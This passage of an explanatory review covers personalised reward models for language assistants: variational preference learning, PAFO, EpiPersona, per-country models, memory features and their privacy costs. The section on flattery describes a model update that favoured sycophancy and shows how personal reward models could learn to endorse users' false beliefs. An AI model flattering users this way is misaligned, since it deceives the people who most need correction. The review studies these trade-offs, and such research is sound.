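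Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and still want the practice to stop.

Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that the floor reflects a particular culture by arguing that each part can be checked against something other than opinion. Facts can show whether a claim is accurate, and results can show whether advice worked. This is convincing for a false statement about vaccines but less so for competence, because someone has to decide which results count. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal should decide that, and they treat disputes about the goal as legitimate trade-offs.

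In the financial-aid example, the floor would probably rule out a chatbot that hides aid from a student who asks how to pay for college, because Kazeev and Phan consider it dishonest to leave things out to win approval. The floor wouldn't settle whether to mention aid briefly or explain it fully to a student who hasn't asked, so the developer would still need a rule for combining preferences.

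## Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer can also use a personalised reward model instead of one set of scores for everyone. It scores an answer differently depending on who is asking, so r(a) becomes r(a, u), where u is the information available about the user. The college chatbot could then explain financial aid fully to students who need it and leave it out for the rest. A personal comfort model is similarly fitted to one office worker's temperature votes. Both approaches are limited because most people supply very few votes.

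### How a reward model learns who is asking

The simplest method is to train a separate reward model on each person's choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found this method hard to outperform, but the users in their data had each made thousands of choices. Most other methods train one model for all users and give it an input that identifies each user, such as a learned list of numbers. In the same comparison, the best shared method was up to 6% more accurate than separate models, because it could also use the choices of people with similar tastes.

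Many later papers compare their methods with an early common baseline, variational preference learning. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) treat whatever makes one user different from another as a hidden vector, z, that the model must infer.

Each training example contains one choice to predict and a handful of other choices by the same person. An encoder reads the handful and produces a bell curve over possible values of z. The program draws a z from that curve and passes it to the reward model, which scores the two answers in the remaining pair. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

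log P(recorded choice, given z) - KL(this user's curve, standard curve)

The first term rewards the encoder for putting into z whatever helps predict the person's choices. The second keeps each user's z close to one standard curve unless their choices give a reason to move away from it. The model gets no labels for what the numbers in z mean. The only extra data it needs is a record of which choices came from the same person.

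To use the model, a developer asks a new user to make perhaps two to eight comparisons. The encoder turns these into a z, and the reward model scores answers for that z without retraining. Poddar and colleagues also trained simulated robots to adapt their behaviour to z. Choosing the comparisons that would reveal most about z halved the number the robots needed. Poddar and colleagues' language experiments tested only the reward models.

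Votes don't determine the scale of a person's scores, and in the robot experiments the size of the scores varied widely across values of z. The researchers fixed this by replacing each score with the predicted chance that the user would prefer that option to the others, which amounts to a Borda count for one person.

For the tests with language, the researchers removed the pairs of answers on which all the simulated users agreed. In one test, half of the users always preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. These two types disagreed on every remaining pair, so an ordinary reward model, shared by all users, could hardly do better than chance. It predicted 50% of their choices, and the personalised model predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%.

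### What a few choices reveal

In the financial-aid example, asking a student a few questions can help the chatbot choose a better answer. Suppose each question asks the student to choose between an answer that omits aid and one that explains it fully, and students' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Students who need aid choose the full explanation 73% of the time, and the others choose it 43% of the time. The chatbot uses the student's choices to estimate the chance that the student needs aid, then gives the answer with the highest expected value.

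| Questions asked | Average value to the 80% | Average value to the 20% | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Ten | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Enough to be certain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without answers from students, the chatbot's only information is that one student in five needs aid, so it mentions aid briefly to everyone. A new user of a personalised model therefore starts with a default built for the average person.

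After two questions, the chatbot explains aid fully to anyone who chose the full explanation twice and omits aid for anyone who rejected that explanation twice. Most of the benefit goes to the minority. The majority does slightly worse than before, because 18% of them choose the full explanation twice by chance and get an answer they don't much want. About 7% of the students who need aid reject the explanation twice by chance and hear nothing about aid.

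This chatbot is given both groups' values, but a real one has to learn them. In one test in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the method's win rate rose from 52% with no questions to 85% after about five, but in another it took about 34 questions to reach 86%. Dong and colleagues gave several methods between 30 and 300 choices from each new user. The best method had been trained on many users to predict a person's tastes from a few examples, and it came close to a model trained on 100,000 of the new user's choices. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared one.

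### Why rare tastes are harder to learn

A reward model trained on pooled preferences matches the majority's preferences more closely than the minority's. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the minority's distance from the pooled result grows with the majority's share. If 80% of people belong to a group that prefers an answer 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 10% of the time, the pooled rate is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's.

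*PAFO* shows that personalisation often fails to remove this problem. It simulated two populations. The first had 100 users, each with tastes drawn from a mixture of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15 users who agreed least with the others. The second had 500 users, of whom 60% preferred an academic writing style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of three minority styles. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

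| Method | First population, minority | First population, majority | Second population, minority | Second population, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Learned vector for each user | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on minority choices | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
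| Minority specialists only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Variational preference learning served both minorities slightly worse than a model without personalisation. Learned user vectors did much better, but in the first population a 19-point gap remained between minority and majority.

The researchers attribute this to minority users supplying less training data. Every user in their experiments supplied 20 choices, so minority groups supplied less data because they had fewer members. A style favored by 5% of the population accounted for 25 people and 500 of the 10,000 choices. The parts of the model that everyone shares, including the part that interprets a user's history, therefore learned mainly from people with other tastes. Dong and colleagues found something similar with eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of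 the time. A reward model trained only for that user captured their preferences, but the best shared model did so only partly.

A reward model has little to go on for a new user with unusual tastes, because the user has made few choices and there are few similar people to learn from. But the user's first choices may be the most useful. In PAFO, giving the model one example of a user's past choices improved its accuracy much more than adding a second.

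### PAFO's specialists

PAFO is meant to help minorities without making results worse for the majority. It starts with a personalised reward model trained on everyone's choices, which in practice specialises in the majority's preferences. The researchers copy this model and train each copy further on one minority's choices. As the table shows, the copies predict their own group's preferences very well and the majority's badly.

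The last step combines the specialist models into one. For each pair of answers in the training data, the specialist for that user's group scores how much better one answer is than the other. The new model starts as a copy of a minority group's specialist and learns to reproduce both these scores and the recorded choices. Computer scientists call this distillation. The new model takes as input a vector for the user and some of their past choices, but no group label, so the developer needs to sort people into groups only during training.

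PAFO raised minority accuracy by about five points over the model it started from in both populations, and did not lower majority accuracy in either. In the first population, it correctly predicted only five more of the 300 minority test choices than simply giving minority choices extra weight did, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, its lead over extra weighting was also under two points, but extra weighting, unlike PAFO, lowered majority accuracy by two points.

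The gap did not close, and in the first population the minority was still 16 points behind the majority. The researchers tested PAFO only on users it had trained on, so the results don't show how well it would serve new users. They also did not check any of the results with people.

### One reward model per country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* uses real choices from the PRISM dataset to produce a reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The method starts from a global reward model trained on general data and uses it to decide which of a country's choices to focus on.

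First, a filter keeps the choices on which the country's raters and the global model disagree, and discards most of the rest as things the model already knows. Then each remaining choice gets the weight

weight = e^((r(chosen) - r(rejected)) / β), up to a maximum of 1

where the scores are the global model's. With β at 1, a choice that the global model opposes by half a point has a weight of 0.61, and one it opposes by three points has a weight of 0.05. Mild disagreements therefore count for much more than severe ones, which the researchers suspect of being errors.

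They tried this with a small reward model and a larger one. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries. "Disputed choices" are those where a country's raters disagreed with the global model.

| Training on the country's choices | Small model, all choices | Small model, disputed choices | Larger model, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) | 62.6% |
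| All choices, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

For the small model, the full method beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on average. An untuned version did best in Mexico, where it gained almost seven points, but did slightly worse than ordinary training in four of the seven countries. For the larger model, filtering made the results worse, and using weights alone improved them by about 0.2 points.

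Each country gets its own copy, so people elsewhere lose nothing. The harm falls on people within the country who agree with the global model. We can infer from the figures that the small model trained only on filtered choices got about 35% of the undisputed choices right. The global model had got all of them right. The full method avoids this drop, but it still differs from the country's raters on about 71% of disputed choices, hardly less often than ordinary training does. The researchers regard a very high score on those choices as a warning that the model has become skewed. That is a reasonable concern, but it also means the method makes little progress on the choices that set a country apart.

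Grouping people by country is also crude, because it still relies on an average. The researchers acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country, and that all their data are in English, including the data from Chile and Mexico.

### Lasting traits and passing needs

A person's choices also vary with what they are doing. Someone who wants a quick answer at work may enjoy a long one at home. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate lasting traits from the needs of the moment.

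For each of a user's past choices, a language model produces a vector that represents a possible reason for it. The system replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, a list of vectors learned from everybody's choices. If one person prefers short answers at work and another prefers them when shopping, both preferences can end up as the same entry, which discards details specific to the occasion. The system then computes scores from the user's entries and the current conversation.

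EpiPersona's experiments, unlike PAFO's, used real people whom the model had never seen. On PRISM, an ordinary reward model predicted about 57% of choices, variational preference learning 58%, and EpiPersona 59 to 60%, depending on the size of the language model. On choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, EpiPersona scored three to eight points higher than the ordinary model, but each figure had a margin of error of more than five points.

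The 25-point gain that variational preference learning made with simulated users shrinks to one or two points with real ones. Real people are less consistent than simulated ones and often agree with each other, so personalisation adds less. EpiPersona's main advantage was in conversations unlike the user's earlier ones, where its accuracy fell by about four points, while the accuracy of two rival methods that summarise the user in words fell by 14 and 18. The paper doesn't report separate results for people with common and uncommon tastes, so the gain for minorities and the loss for the majority are both unknown.

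*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* proposes a much simpler method, Preference-Aware RLHF, which sorts choices into three clusters and trains a separate reward model on each. The researchers tested it on 971 choices by 60 simulated raters, who wanted short, detailed or technical answers.

| Group | One shared reward model | One reward model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
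| "Minority" 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

All three groups gained, but each had 20 raters, so the "minority" and "majority" labels don't reflect group size, and the experiment can't show what happens to a small group. The shared model also did worse than chance overall, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The test does show that keeping votes separate can help all groups when their preferences conflict, even though the clusters matched the true groups only loosely.

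*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reviews the wider literature and calls the evidence for personalisation mixed, because some studies find that models without it do as well or better. Larger reward models are also not always better at recognising individual preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 66 to 75% across three subject areas, and a version with 20 billion scored 63 to 67%.

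### Memory, instructions and personalities

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by giving the model text about the user or the desired style along with the request, without changing the model that pooled training produced. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023, a memory of earlier conversations in 2024 and a choice of preset personalities in 2025. Claude and Gemini have similar features.

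Custom instructions let people express preferences that they can't express by voting, such as the conditional wishes of many PRISM participants. There is little public data on who uses these controls. Anyone who doesn't change them gets the default, much like the German office workers whose heated chairs were off until they switched them on. Instructions also help only people who know what to ask for, and a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't tell a chatbot to mention it.

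Memory doesn't require that knowledge, because the assistant works out for itself what matters about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested how well recent models do this, using 550 real conversations by 50 people. The models had to extract facts about the user, decide which were relevant to a new request, and use them in an answer.

The models made mistakes at every step. Human judges rejected or doubted more of the facts extracted from real conversations than from simulated ones. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In another 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as crediting the user with five years of marketing experience after reading a fictional cover letter. Models then considered 20 to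 40% more facts relevant than people did. In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised answer no better than a generic one, although AI judges widely preferred it.

The judges were not the users, who might have valued the personal touches more. Some of the errors are also easy to reduce. In a small trial, Zhang, Liu and August trained a second model to flag unsupported facts and sent those facts back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

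### Flattery and other costs to the user

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that a pooled reward model can learn to favour flattery, and personal reward models can also learn which users like it. Suppose users choose between an answer that endorses their false belief and one that corrects it. Half of them choose the endorsement 60% of the time, and the other half choose it 40% of the time. Their votes cancel out in a pooled model, so training leaves the rate of endorsement where it started, at, say, 20%. With a personal reward model for each half and β at 0.1, the first half would get endorsements 94% of the time and the second half 0.4% of the time. Personalisation would protect users who prefer to be corrected, but those who most need correction would rarely get it.

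Dong and colleagues found that personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. They took a model that was already good at both and trained it further on individual users' choices, and its scores on tests of those abilities fell by up to 20%. This happened with the two simulated datasets, where users disagreed strongly, but not with real people's choices between summaries, where they disagreed little. Personalisation therefore seems to weaken these abilities most when users disagree strongly, which is also when it could help most.

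A shared model can narrow people's views too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites an experiment in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The experiment doesn't show that personal models would do less harm, and Gârbacea accepts that they could trap people in their existing views.

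### Guessing who someone is

A system that has seen few of a user's choices may guess their preferences from the group they seem to belong to. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) describes a way to fill in a group's answers to survey questions without asking anyone. The method starts with random answers and keeps changing them until a language model can predict each one as well as possible from the others. With these invented answers as examples in its prompt, a model predicted the group's other opinions as well as it did with real survey answers, at 71.7% against 71.2% in a test on countries.

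That test counted the most common answer in each country as correct, so a model could score 100% and be wrong about everyone who gave a different answer. Answers can also become more coherent by becoming more stereotyped. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes instead of people's observed preferences. The offensiveness datasets also showed that a label is weak evidence about any one person.

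Guessing also worked unevenly. It improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues found that groups that appeared little in the model's training data benefited least, so guesses are least reliable for the people whom pooled votes are also likely to miss. For those groups, asking people the questions the model was least certain about helped more than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

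### Privacy

More accurate guesses about a user create a privacy problem. If the college chatbot infers that a student needs financial aid, its record of that student contains an estimate of the family's income, even if the student never mentioned money. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their persona vectors could encode political beliefs, health conditions or economic status in the same way, and that someone could use them for surveillance or tailored persuasion.

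They suggest keeping each user's data on their own device, or adding random noise so that nobody can recover an individual's details. Noise probably disadvantages minorities, because it can easily hide a preference that few people share. Gârbacea wants people to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them. That is easier with a memory written in sentences than with a hidden vector whose numbers have no stated meaning.

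So far, these risks have largely been argued rather than measured. None of the experiments with PAFO, EpiPersona or variational preference learning tested whether an outsider could recover sensitive facts from a user's vector.

### Answers that affect other people

A heated chair warms only the person sitting in it, but an assistant's answer can affect someone who never used the assistant. For example, a personal reward model could learn that a parent likes advice endorsing physical punishment of children, which Kazeev and Phan noted has wide support. The advice would satisfy the parent, but the model would not account for the child's preferences. In a pooled model, adults who disagree with the parent would have at least some influence on the answer.

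The same applies when an assistant helps a user write to an employee, screen tenants or campaign for a cause. The paper on country-specific reward models warns that the techniques for fitting a model to a community could also produce misinformation tailored to a region. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that predicting each individual's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. When a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars, its residents need to know what their neighbours think, and an assistant that tells each resident what they like to hear won't help them find out.

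### Limits on what may adapt

Gârbacea answers these objections by proposing that models adapt only within limits. A model may freely adapt its style, tone, length, format and technical level to the user. On sensitive subjects or with vulnerable people, it may adapt if the user can see and control what it is doing. Factual accuracy, safety and anything that could harm third parties stay the same for everyone. This resembles Kazeev and Phan's fixed floor, but Gârbacea puts more emphasis on how much can safely vary above it.

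Gârbacea also responds to several practical objections. One is that pooled models already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare these models with, and that the average hides the people who are badly served. Another objection is that billions of personal models would cost too much. Gârbacea answers that a developer can store a small set of adjustments for each user on top of one shared model, and that existing software can serve thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. To the objection that people's preferences change with mood and context, Gârbacea responds that a system should model those changes instead of ignoring individuals.

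The first reply is convincing, and the gaps in ordinary reward models support it. Gârbacea's claim that personalisation helps minorities without making anyone else worse off is harder to accept. PAFO achieved something close to this in simulations, but Dong and colleagues found losses in safety and reasoning. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30% on a benchmark of personalised writing and prediction tasks, but gains in predicting which answers real people prefer have been much smaller.

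The limits on personalisation are also less clear than they look. The length of an answer is a matter of style, but the easiest way to shorten the college chatbot's answer is to drop the part about financial aid. A safer rule would be to mention aid at least briefly to everyone and personalise only how much further detail to give.

In the earlier example with two questions, that rule raises the average value to students who need aid from 0.77 to 0.81 and lowers it for the others from 0.92 to 0.90. With ten questions, students who need aid gain only 0.02 and the others lose 0.03. A fixed minimum is therefore most useful for new users, for whom the model has the least information, and becomes less worthwhile as that information grows. A developer could relax it once a user's record is long enough, but only for information that a person could miss without serious harm if the model is wrong about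 them.
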